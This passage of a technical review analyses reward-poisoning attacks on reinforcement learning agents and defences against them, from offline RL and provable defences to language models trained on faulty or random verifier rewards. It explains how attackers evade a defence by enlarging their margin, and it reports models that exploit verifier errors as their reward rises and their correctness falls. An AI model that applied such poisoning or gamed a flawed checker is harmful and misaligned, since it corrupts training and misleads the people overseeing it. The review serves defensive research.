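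Xu and colleagues found another departure from the assumption when they tested a version of their attack that only made the bad policy look good. It did less damage than the full attack, which also lowers the rewards of good policies. They suggest that an agent may still converge to a good policy even if the bad one scores highest under the false rewards, because those rewards are harder to learn from. Lowering the rewards of good policies makes up for some of the learner's inefficiency.

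### Good policies from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 offline agents, many of them on wrong rewards. They replaced the true rewards with zeros or with random values between 0 and 1, or reversed their sign. Some agents trained on these wrong rewards still learned good policies. ATAC in the table is a provably pessimistic algorithm.

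| Dataset and learner | True rewards | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium, ATAC | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper medium-replay, ATAC | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah medium, CQL | 57.2 | 43.2 | 43.5 | 42.7 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert, CQL | 75.2 | 81.2 | 69.6 | 42.4 |

On Hopper medium, agents trained on wrong rewards did better than agents trained on the true ones. They also far outscored the policy that produced the data (44.3) and an agent trained to imitate that policy (53.3), so imitation can't explain the result.

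Part of Li and colleagues' explanation is that a pessimistic agent expects the worst wherever the data run out, so it prefers to stay within the data for as long as possible. They call this the survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the reward in the dataset subject to a constraint against leaving the data.

Second, the data are often biased towards good behaviour. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so the longer episodes in the data tend to have higher returns. An agent that only tries to keep the episode from ending therefore learns much of what the task requires. Li and colleagues call a dataset positively biased if every policy that nearly solves the constrained problem under the wrong rewards is also nearly optimal under the true ones.

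One small example is a grid with a key to reach and lava to avoid. Touching lava ended the episode early, while an agent that reached the key could stay there forever. A pessimistic agent learned to reach the key with each of three kinds of wrong reward. An agent that imitated the data failed, because copying familiar actions one at a time can lead to a state the data don't cover.

### When each offline result applies

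The survival result is compatible with Xu and colleagues' assumption, because the agent optimises the false reward, but only among supported policies. PSPI, another provably pessimistic algorithm, is a clear example on Hopper medium-replay. Trained on reversed rewards, it kept the robot upright for all 1,000 steps and scored 31.0, compared with 101.4 when trained on true rewards. A robot that stood still for the whole episode would score about the same as the 31.0, since the true reward includes 1 per step for staying upright. Reversing the signs penalises forward movement, so PSPI apparently learned to survive without hopping forward.

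The worst policies in the data therefore limit how far an attacker can reduce performance. HalfCheetah medium-expert contains two levels of behaviour, and CQL with reversed rewards scored 42.4, almost the same as its score on the medium data alone. If every policy supported by the data scored between 80 and 95, no false rewards could push an efficient pessimistic agent below 80. A targeted attacker is also limited, because a sufficiently pessimistic agent won't learn a target policy that the data don't support, whatever the rewards.

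This could explain why the policy contrast attack did the most damage on two medium-replay datasets, whose varied behaviour gives the attacker more bad policies to choose from. Li and colleagues also conclude that diverse data, which researchers usually recommend collecting, can make an agent more sensitive to wrong rewards. But Xu and colleagues' main comparison used only one algorithm per dataset, so it doesn't isolate the effect of diversity.

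Li and colleagues' experiments make their agents look safer than a poisoned agent would be. When they used wrong rewards for Hopper and Walker2d, they removed the transitions in which the robot falls. Otherwise, falling would count as staying within the data. An attacker who changes only rewards leaves those transitions in the dataset. If the rewards are reversed, falling at once may then be the best policy, since it avoids the penalty for every later step. This probably contributes to the Hopper scores of 0.7 and 16.9 in Xu and colleagues' experiments with all rewards reversed.

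They also chose the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and type of reward, based on how well the agent performed under the true rewards. A victim who has only poisoned rewards can't do that. The results show that the right degree of pessimism can protect an agent, but not that a victim would know what that degree is.

### An agent that looks for signs of an attack

A victim can also design the learner to account for possible poisoning. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who knows the environment and makes the smallest change to the rewards, measured by Euclidean distance, that makes the target policy outperform every other deterministic policy by a chosen margin m. The agent knows the dynamics and all the false rewards, but not the true ones.

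Suppose an environment has one state and two actions, A with a true reward of 1 and B with a true reward of 0. The attacker wants the agent to choose B, with a margin of m = 0.1 between the poisoned rewards. The smallest sufficient change lowers A's reward to 0.45 and raises B's to 0.55. An undefended agent then chooses B and gets a true reward of 0.

The defended agent reasons backwards. B leads by exactly 0.1, which is where an economical attacker would have stopped. The true rewards could then be 0.45 + x for A and 0.55 − x for B, where x is zero or any positive number. If the agent chooses A with probability q, its true expected reward is

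0.45q + 0.55(1 − q) + x(2q − 1).

If q is below 0.5, a large x makes this arbitrarily bad. If q is at least 0.5, the worst case is x = 0, where the agent does best with q = 0.5. So it chooses at random and gets a true reward of 0.5.

In a larger environment, the agent first finds the policy that is optimal under the false rewards, which must be the attacker's target. It then looks for every change of one action in one state that puts this policy behind by exactly m. Let ψ be the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state and action. The agent solves

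maximise ⟨ψ, R̂⟩ subject to ⟨ψ′ − ψ†, ψ⟩ ≥ 0 for every suspicious change.

ψ† belongs to the target policy and ψ′ to the same policy with the suspicious change. The brackets mean multiplying matching entries and summing the results, so ⟨ψ, R̂⟩ is the average reward under the false rewards. The constraints stop the agent from favouring the behaviour that the attacker may have made too attractive. Standard methods can solve this problem efficiently because it is linear.

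Banihashem and colleagues prove that the resulting policy's true return is at least as high as its return under the false rewards. In a chain of four states, an undefended agent had a true return of −0.42 and the defended agent 0.03, while the best possible was 0.34. (The caption gives −0.42 as the target policy's return under the false rewards, but this must be a slip, because the target policy is optimal there.)

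A second bound compares the defended agent's loss with the loss from following the target policy. In the two-action example, the bound is 0.5, which equals the defended agent's actual loss. The bound depends on how the target policy's actions affect later states. Where its condition fails, some true rewards consistent with the evidence make the defended agent arbitrarily worse than the undefended one.

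### The cost of distrust

The defended agent is inefficient by design in the poisoned environment. In the two-action example, its value gap there is 0.05 and its action gap is 0.5, so a proof that assumes near-optimal actions doesn't apply to it. The agent behaves the same way in an unpoisoned environment with the same rewards. If the true values are 0.45 and 0.55, it chooses at random and gets 0.50 on average instead of 0.55.

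The agent can lose much more reward if it doesn't know m and has to assume an upper limit for it. Suppose the true rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B, and nobody has changed them. With an assumed limit of 0.2, B's lead of 1 is too large to have come from an attack, so the agent chooses B. With a limit of 2, the lead could have come from an attack, so the agent chooses at random and loses half its reward on average.

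An attacker can evade a low limit by changing the rewards only slightly more. When the true rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B, raising m from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the total change to the rewards only from 1.1 to 1.3. An agent with a limit of 0.2 then treats the false rewards as true and chooses B every time. Banihashem and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the agent underestimates m.

In tests on environments with 9 and 18 states, the defence clearly improved on the target policy as long as the assumed limit was at least m. Adding random noise to the rewards after the attack made the defence less effective, because the noise removed the exact ties that reveal an attack. Allowing approximate ties helped when the rewards were noisy but could hurt performance when they were not.

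The defence would probably not stop the penalty attacks on deep agents. Black-box attackers have to set their penalties high, so the target policy's lead may be too large to look suspicious. The defence also needs exact dynamics and a table of rewards, and Banihashem and colleagues leave extending it to neural networks for future work.

### Language models that improve with random rewards

Language models learn mathematics and programming partly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and usually gives 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported that this training may work without checking the answers. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with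 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards.

Random rewards can't show whether a model fails to optimise its reward. If every answer has the same chance of a reward, every policy has the same expected reward, so all are optimal. The model's value gap is then zero whatever it learns, so the efficient-learner assumption can't be used to predict whether its accuracy will rise or fall.

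Rewards for wrong answers are more informative. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments and included a reward for matching wrong answers that the model often gave. This reward also improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct gained little or got worse. This doesn't prove that Qwen ignored the reward, because it could have learned wrong answers to the training questions and still improved on the test questions. To find out, researchers would need to report the reward during training alongside the test accuracy.

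Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to data contamination, meaning that Qwen had already seen the test problems. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer in 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen reproduced none exactly and answered only 2% correctly.

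The standard chat format also exaggerated the gains by substantially lowering the untrained Qwen model's accuracy. Much of the apparent improvement only restored the accuracy the model already had without that format. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise notes that Qwen-Math is highly sensitive to prompt format.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic expressions to rule out memorisation. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly damaged the model's mathematical ability. The efficient-learner assumption predicts the last result, because reversed rewards favour wrong answers.

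Wu and colleagues say these results rule out the rival explanation that Qwen is good enough at mathematics to benefit from noisy training. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies use different prompts, models and training settings, and some report gains outside the Qwen family. It also describes a third explanation, that clipping, which limits how far one update can change the model, strengthens Qwen's existing tendency to reason in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* finds that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are.

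Two later papers look at what the model has already learned. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards make Qwen retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares checkpoints from different stages of a model's earlier training. Early checkpoints barely improved with either correct or random rewards, and later ones improved with correct rewards. Some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy, but only from mid-training checkpoints. The same reward can therefore affect a model differently depending on its stage of training.

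### Do language models follow a wrong reward?

Faulty checking programs provide better evidence than random rewards because they consistently favour certain wrong answers, as a fixed poisoning rule would. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) keeps one imperfect checker fixed throughout training. In this experiment the language model optimised the false reward, and its correctness fell as its reward rose. Correcting the reward reversed the trend.

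*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares seven degraded checkers with an exact one. One degraded checker uses a proxy for whether the cited reasons are sufficient to decide which answers to accept. It reduced the true reward in every replication run, significantly in most. A second checker, too lenient in a different way, did more damage. Neither paper involves an attacker who chooses the errors to suit a goal and a budget, so the results don't show how much corruption a deliberate attack would need.

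A model also can't learn to exploit an error until it produces an output that triggers it. *Checking the Checkers* cites work in which a model was too weak to produce such an output and so never learned to use the error. Llama-3.1-8B resisted even after researchers had primed it to exploit errors, unlike Qwen models of similar size. This resembles the chain of states that random exploration couldn't cross, except that earlier training determines which answers the model is likely to try.

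Many training methods also deliberately keep the model close to the original. The objective Wu and colleagues describe subtracts a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from it. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and an attacker reverses the rewards. If the model maximises the raw reward minus this penalty, treating each answer as a single action, it still answers correctly 36% of the time when β = 1. Its value gap under the false rewards is then 0.36 even with perfect training. With β = 0.1, it almost never answers correctly, so a penalty this weak gives almost no protection.

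A learner can also correct its rewards for known error rates. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, study a checker that accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones at random. If it accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, the learner can count each acceptance as 1.29 and each rejection as −0.14. Right answers then receive 1 on average and wrong answers 0. Cai and colleagues report that this correction improved training, as did a second one that needs only the rate at which the checker rejects right answers. They also report that the second was more stable under heavy noise.

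Random errors of this kind still leave right answers with more reward on average, but a deliberate attack can remove that advantage with few errors overall. If the attacker always rewards one particular wrong answer that the model initially gives on 1% of its attempts, the checker's measured error rate stays low at first. After a correction based on that rate, the wrong answer would still earn as much reward as the right one.

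## Environments that resist poisoning even when the learner is efficient

A targeted attack can fail because the learner doesn't find the target policy, even though the false rewards make it optimal. It can also fail because no false rewards that the attacker can give would make the target policy optimal. In that case, even an efficient learner would correctly choose another policy. Researchers could rarely tell these causes apart in the experiments described so far, because they didn't check which policies were optimal under the false rewards. For some environments, they can use theory to tell which cause applies.

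### Limits on the change at each step

Zhang and colleagues ask how large the per-step budget B must be to attack table-based Q-learning. They prove that the agent's estimates eventually stay within B/(1 − γ) of the true values, where γ is the discount factor, even if the attacker adapts to the agent. The attacker can therefore lower the estimate for the best action and raise the estimate for the target action by at most this amount each. Let G be the largest difference in true value, over all states, between the best action and the target action.

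- If B is below (1 − γ)G/2, no attack can keep the target policy in place.
- If B is above (1 + γ)G/2, a fixed rule can.

In the corridor, stepping right from the leftmost cell is worth about 0.139 more than walking into the wall. With γ = 0.9, the lower threshold is 0.0069 and the upper one is 0.132, 19 times as high. Attacks still worked in simulation at B = 0.1, so the upper threshold isn't tight. The theory doesn't show where the real boundary lies between the two.

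Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good and bad actions differ widely in value. This would help only if the attacker's per-step budget, B, stayed the same, and attackers in the deep RL experiments had large budgets. Even if G equaled the full range of returns in MountainCar, which is 100, the lower threshold would be only 0.5 for γ = 0.99, well below the B = 2.5 that Xu and colleagues used.

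The protection also depends on the agent having accurate estimates, which are guaranteed only after it has tried every action in every state many times. In a corridor, this can take exponentially long. Until then, even an attacker below the lower threshold may mislead the agent.

### Rewards with a fixed range

If rewards have to stay between 0 and 1, an attack can be impossible at any budget. *Understanding The Limits Of Poisoning Attacks In Episodic Reinforcement Learning* proves this with a two-state environment and two-step episodes. The agent can stay in its current state or switch to the other. Staying earns a reward of 0.25 in state 1 and 0.6 in state 2, and switching earns 1 in both. The target policy is always to stay, and the attacker may not change the rewards for staying.

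From state 1, the target policy returns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. An agent that switches first and then stays gets at least 0.6, even if the attacker lowers the reward to 0 for switching, so no efficient learner will adopt the target policy. If the attacker could lower that reward to −0.2, switching and then staying would return 0.4 and the attack would work.

An inefficient learner can be easier to poison here. An agent that looks only at the next reward compares 0.25 with 0 in state 1 and 0.6 with 0 in state 2, so it learns to stay put in either state.

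The attacker could also succeed by raising the reward for staying in state 1, but it would then have to change the rewards by a total of more than 0.1 in every episode that starts there, so the overall change would grow linearly with the length of training. The useful question is therefore whether an attack can succeed with an overall change that grows more slowly than this, or sublinearly.

### A test for environments with shared features

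Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues answer this question for linear MDPs. In a linear MDP, a list of d numbers φ(s, a), called features, describes each combination of state and action. The features determine both the reward and the next state:

- R(s, a) = φ(s, a)·θ
- P(s′ | s, a) = Σᵢ φᵢ(s, a) Pᵢ(s′)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and summing the results. θ is a list of reward weights, and each Pᵢ is a probability distribution over next states. θ and the Pᵢ may differ between steps of an episode. The features can be complicated functions of the state and action, such as the output of a neural network. An ordinary table is the special case where each state-action pair has its own feature.

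Because different actions share features, a false reward for one action can affect what the learner expects from another. To test whether this stops an attack, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues look for false reward weights θ̂ that give the target policy the largest possible lead, m:

maximise m, subject to

1. Q̂(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q̂(s, a) + m for every action a other than π†(s)
2. φ(s, π†(s))·θ̂ = φ(s, π†(s))·θ
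3. ‖θ̂‖ ≤ √d

Q̂(s, a) is the return under the false rewards from taking action a and following π† afterwards. The first condition makes every other action at least m worse than the target action, and the second leaves the rewards of the target actions unchanged. Both apply only in states that π† visits. The third limits the size of the weights. The problem is a convex quadratic program, so standard software can solve it when the states and actions are finite. By the theorem, an attack with sublinear cost exists against every no-regret learner if and only if m is above zero.

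According to Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, the two-state environment has m = 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. This value depends on two further assumptions. First, false rewards must stay between 0 and 1. The third condition alone would allow a reward of −1 for switching, which would make m positive. Second, some episodes must start in state 2. If all episodes start in state 1, the target policy never visits state 2, so the attacker can reduce every reward there to 0. The rival policy then returns 0 and the attack succeeds.

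### Two actions that share a feature

Suppose an episode is a single choice between A, with a true reward of 0.8, and B, with a true reward of 0.4. The attacker wants the agent to choose B. The only feature is the number of parcels delivered, scaled to 1 for A and 0.5 for B, and θ is 0.8. The second condition keeps B's reward at 0.4, so θ̂ must also be 0.8 and A's reward stays at 0.8. This gives m = 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4.

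The attacker can still send a reward of 0 every time the agent chooses A, but the effect depends on how the agent learns. LSVI-UCB, a standard no-regret algorithm for linear MDPs, fits its weights to past rewards by least squares, adds a bonus for uncertainty and takes the action with the highest total. With rewards of 0 for A and 0.4 for B, the fitted weight can't be negative. A's feature is twice B's, so A's estimated reward is at least as high as B's and its bonus is twice as large. The agent keeps choosing A, and the attacker has to change the reward by 0.8 in every episode.

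Now suppose the features are (0.6, 0.8) for A and (0.5, 0) for B, and θ = (0.8, 0.4), which leaves the true rewards the same as before. B doesn't use the second feature, so the attacker can lower that feature's weight from 0.4 to −0.6. A's reward falls to 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 while B's stays at 0.4, which gives m = 0.4. LSVI-UCB learns to choose B, and the attacker rarely has to intervene after that.

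The sign of m therefore depends on both the environment and how the learner represents it. An agent with a separate table entry for each action would learn to choose B in both cases.

This blurs the line between a resistant environment and an inefficient learner. With one feature, LSVI-UCB keeps getting a false reward of 0 when it could get 0.4, so its value gap in the poisoned environment is as large as possible. It learns efficiently in any environment that its features can describe, but they can't describe the false rewards. If the efficient-learner assumption is taken in its narrow form, the attack fails because the assumption is false in the poisoned environment. In the two-state case, by contrast, no learner that is efficient under the false rewards would follow the target policy.

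### What the theorem proves about learners

When m is positive, Liu and Lai's argument applies with m in place of their minimum gap, so the number of times the learner departs from π† is at most its regret divided by m. The attacker changes rewards only when the learner departs from π†, and the size of each change is limited, so the total change to the rewards is sublinear whenever the regret is.

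As printed, the program leaves a gap in this argument because it considers only one departure from π† followed by a return to it, and compares actions only in states that π† visits. A learner that reaches another state might find a better action there than the one π† prescribes. In the two-state environment with every episode starting in state 1, the attacker must lower the reward for switching in state 2 as well as the reward for staying. The attacker can always do this with a table, but shared features may prevent it.

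For a negative m, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues argue by contradiction. If an attack with a sublinear amount of corruption made LSVI-UCB follow π† almost all the time, the learner would receive the target actions' true rewards so often that the corruption would average out. Its estimates for those actions would approach the true values, and it would still rank them above the alternatives. From its fitted weights, one could construct a θ̂ that satisfies the program with m ≥ 0, which contradicts the assumption that m is negative. They give a shorter argument for m = 0.

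The proof uses a modified LSVI-UCB, with a penalty on large weights that grows during training. Its regret bound grows as T^(3/4), where T here is the number of episodes. It is still a no-regret learner, but this bound is weaker than the √T bound of an order-optimal learner. The penalty is supposed to keep the length of the learner's weight vector below 1/(2S), where S is the number of states. That limit is hard to reconcile with accurate estimates. The one-feature example has one state, so the limit is 0.5, but the correct weight is 0.8. The direct calculation showed that LSVI-UCB still resists the attack in that example, but the general proof seems to need a different limit.

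Even if the proof is sound, "not attackable" is a modest claim. An environment is attackable only if an attacker can succeed against every no-regret learner with little total change to the rewards, so one resistant learner is enough to make it not attackable. Other no-regret learners may still be vulnerable, and the theorem doesn't cover learners without a regret guarantee, such as DQN and PPO.

### The cost when the attacker has to learn the environment

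Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also bound the cost for an attacker who doesn't know the rewards or dynamics. It spends about √T episodes steering the learner towards π† with temporary false rewards and recording the true ones. It then estimates how large a penalty each other action needs and keeps those penalties fixed. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the total change to the rewards is at most

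C ≤ d^(3/2) H^(5/2) S T^(3/4),

where H is the episode length. The average change per episode shrinks only with the fourth root of T, so halving the bound on it takes 16 times as many episodes. The bound also needs several extra conditions:

- The learner belongs to a particular class of optimistic algorithms that learn a model of the environment.
- Episodes start in a chosen set of states, and no action leads out of it.
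- The data vary enough in every direction of the feature space.
- Both stages of the attack succeed, with margins of order 1/S.
- The learner's regret in the second stage stays within a stated limit, despite the misleading rewards from the first.

The last condition again assumes an efficient learner. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues do not prove that the learner satisfies this limit. The attacker also receives the features and the target policy, so it has more information than the black-box attackers of deep agents.

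The bound is of little use for training runs of realistic length. Rewards between 0 and 1 can't change by more than HT in total, and with 20 states, 10 features and episodes of 10 steps, the formula falls below that maximum only after about 1.6 × 10¹⁷ episodes. With continuous states, S is infinite and there is no usable bound.

### Tests with learned features

Most control tasks aren't linear in any obvious set of features. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues therefore used CTRL, a method that trains neural networks to produce features in which a task is approximately linear. Its training is partly random, so repeated runs on the same task give different features and values of m. For each task, the researchers collected 100 sets of features with a positive m, which they call vulnerable, and 100 without, which they call robust.

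They obtained target policies by training agents on changed rewards and then discarding the changed environments. They attacked each instance with their white-box method for up to 20,000 episodes and checked how the victim behaved.

| Task | What the attacker wanted | Goal met, predicted vulnerable | Goal not met, predicted robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Run backwards | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | Climb the hill on the other side | 98% | 88% |
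| Pendulum | Hold the pendulum at 90 degrees | 97% | 93% |

Altogether, the attacks met their goal in 295 of the 300 instances predicted vulnerable and in only 28 of the 300 predicted robust, a difference too large to be due to chance. Results were similar on FrozenLake, a small grid task, at 98% and 93%.

Some of the criteria for a successful attack are loose. A HalfCheetah agent counts as poisoned if its average speed is negative, however slowly it moves backwards. In FrozenLake, an agent counts as poisoned if it doesn't reach its original goal, so a learner that simply fails would count too. The Pendulum criterion is stricter, because the average angle must be within 5 degrees of the target.

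To check whether the attacker's cost tapered off, the researchers also fitted a straight line to the cumulative cost over the first 500 episodes and tested whether later costs stayed below it overall. They stayed below it in all the vulnerable instances, but not in 92–95% of the robust instances for the three control tasks. This test detects a slowdown, but doesn't establish that the cost is sublinear. An attacker who changes every reward at first and 60% of them for the rest of training would also pass, although its cost keeps growing in proportion to training.

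A third measure, the distance between the victim's policy and the target, is harder to interpret. The researchers calculated the distance between the two policy networks' lists of weights. A distance near zero, as in vulnerable HalfCheetah instances, means the two policies must be nearly the same. A large distance doesn't show that they differ, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the list but not the policy. The behavioural results are therefore better evidence that attacks failed in the robust instances.

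An environment that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to another. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues implemented Xu and Singh's adaptive target attack as a baseline, but the success rates above come from their own method. An attack with larger penalties, or with penalties that the features can't represent, might have succeeded in some of the robust instances.

### What the predictions apply to

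The robust and vulnerable instances of HalfCheetah come from the same physical task, so the test can't show that HalfCheetah itself is robust or vulnerable. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge in their main discussion that their characterisation may offer no guarantee for the original environment, but in their conclusion they claim that it accurately predicts attack success in the original environments. The experiments support the narrower claim that m predicts whether this attack works on a particular learner with a particular set of features.

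In a separate test, the researchers added noise to artificial linear MDPs and checked whether the prediction, given by the sign of m, changed. Noise in the transition probabilities never changed it. With the strongest reward noise, the prediction stayed the same in at least 98% of cases where m had been above 0.1 or below −0.1, but in only 60% of cases where m had been closer to zero. Even slight noise in the features often reversed the prediction. A defender who relies on a robust rating therefore needs very accurate features, but learned features are only approximate.

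The experiments also provide little evidence about inefficient learners. The victim in the main plots is the no-regret learner LSVI-UCB, and the additional plots use CTRL-UCB, which combines CTRL's features with a similar exploration bonus. Using them on approximately linear tasks tests whether the theory still holds when the description of the environment contains errors, but not whether it holds for a learner that explores poorly or stops improving.

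Deep agents also treat features differently. DQN usually has separate output weights for each action, so lowering its estimate for one action doesn't directly lower the estimate for another in the same state. The network still links similar states by giving them similar internal features. But those features change as the network trains on the false rewards, so a value of m calculated before the attack may no longer apply during it.
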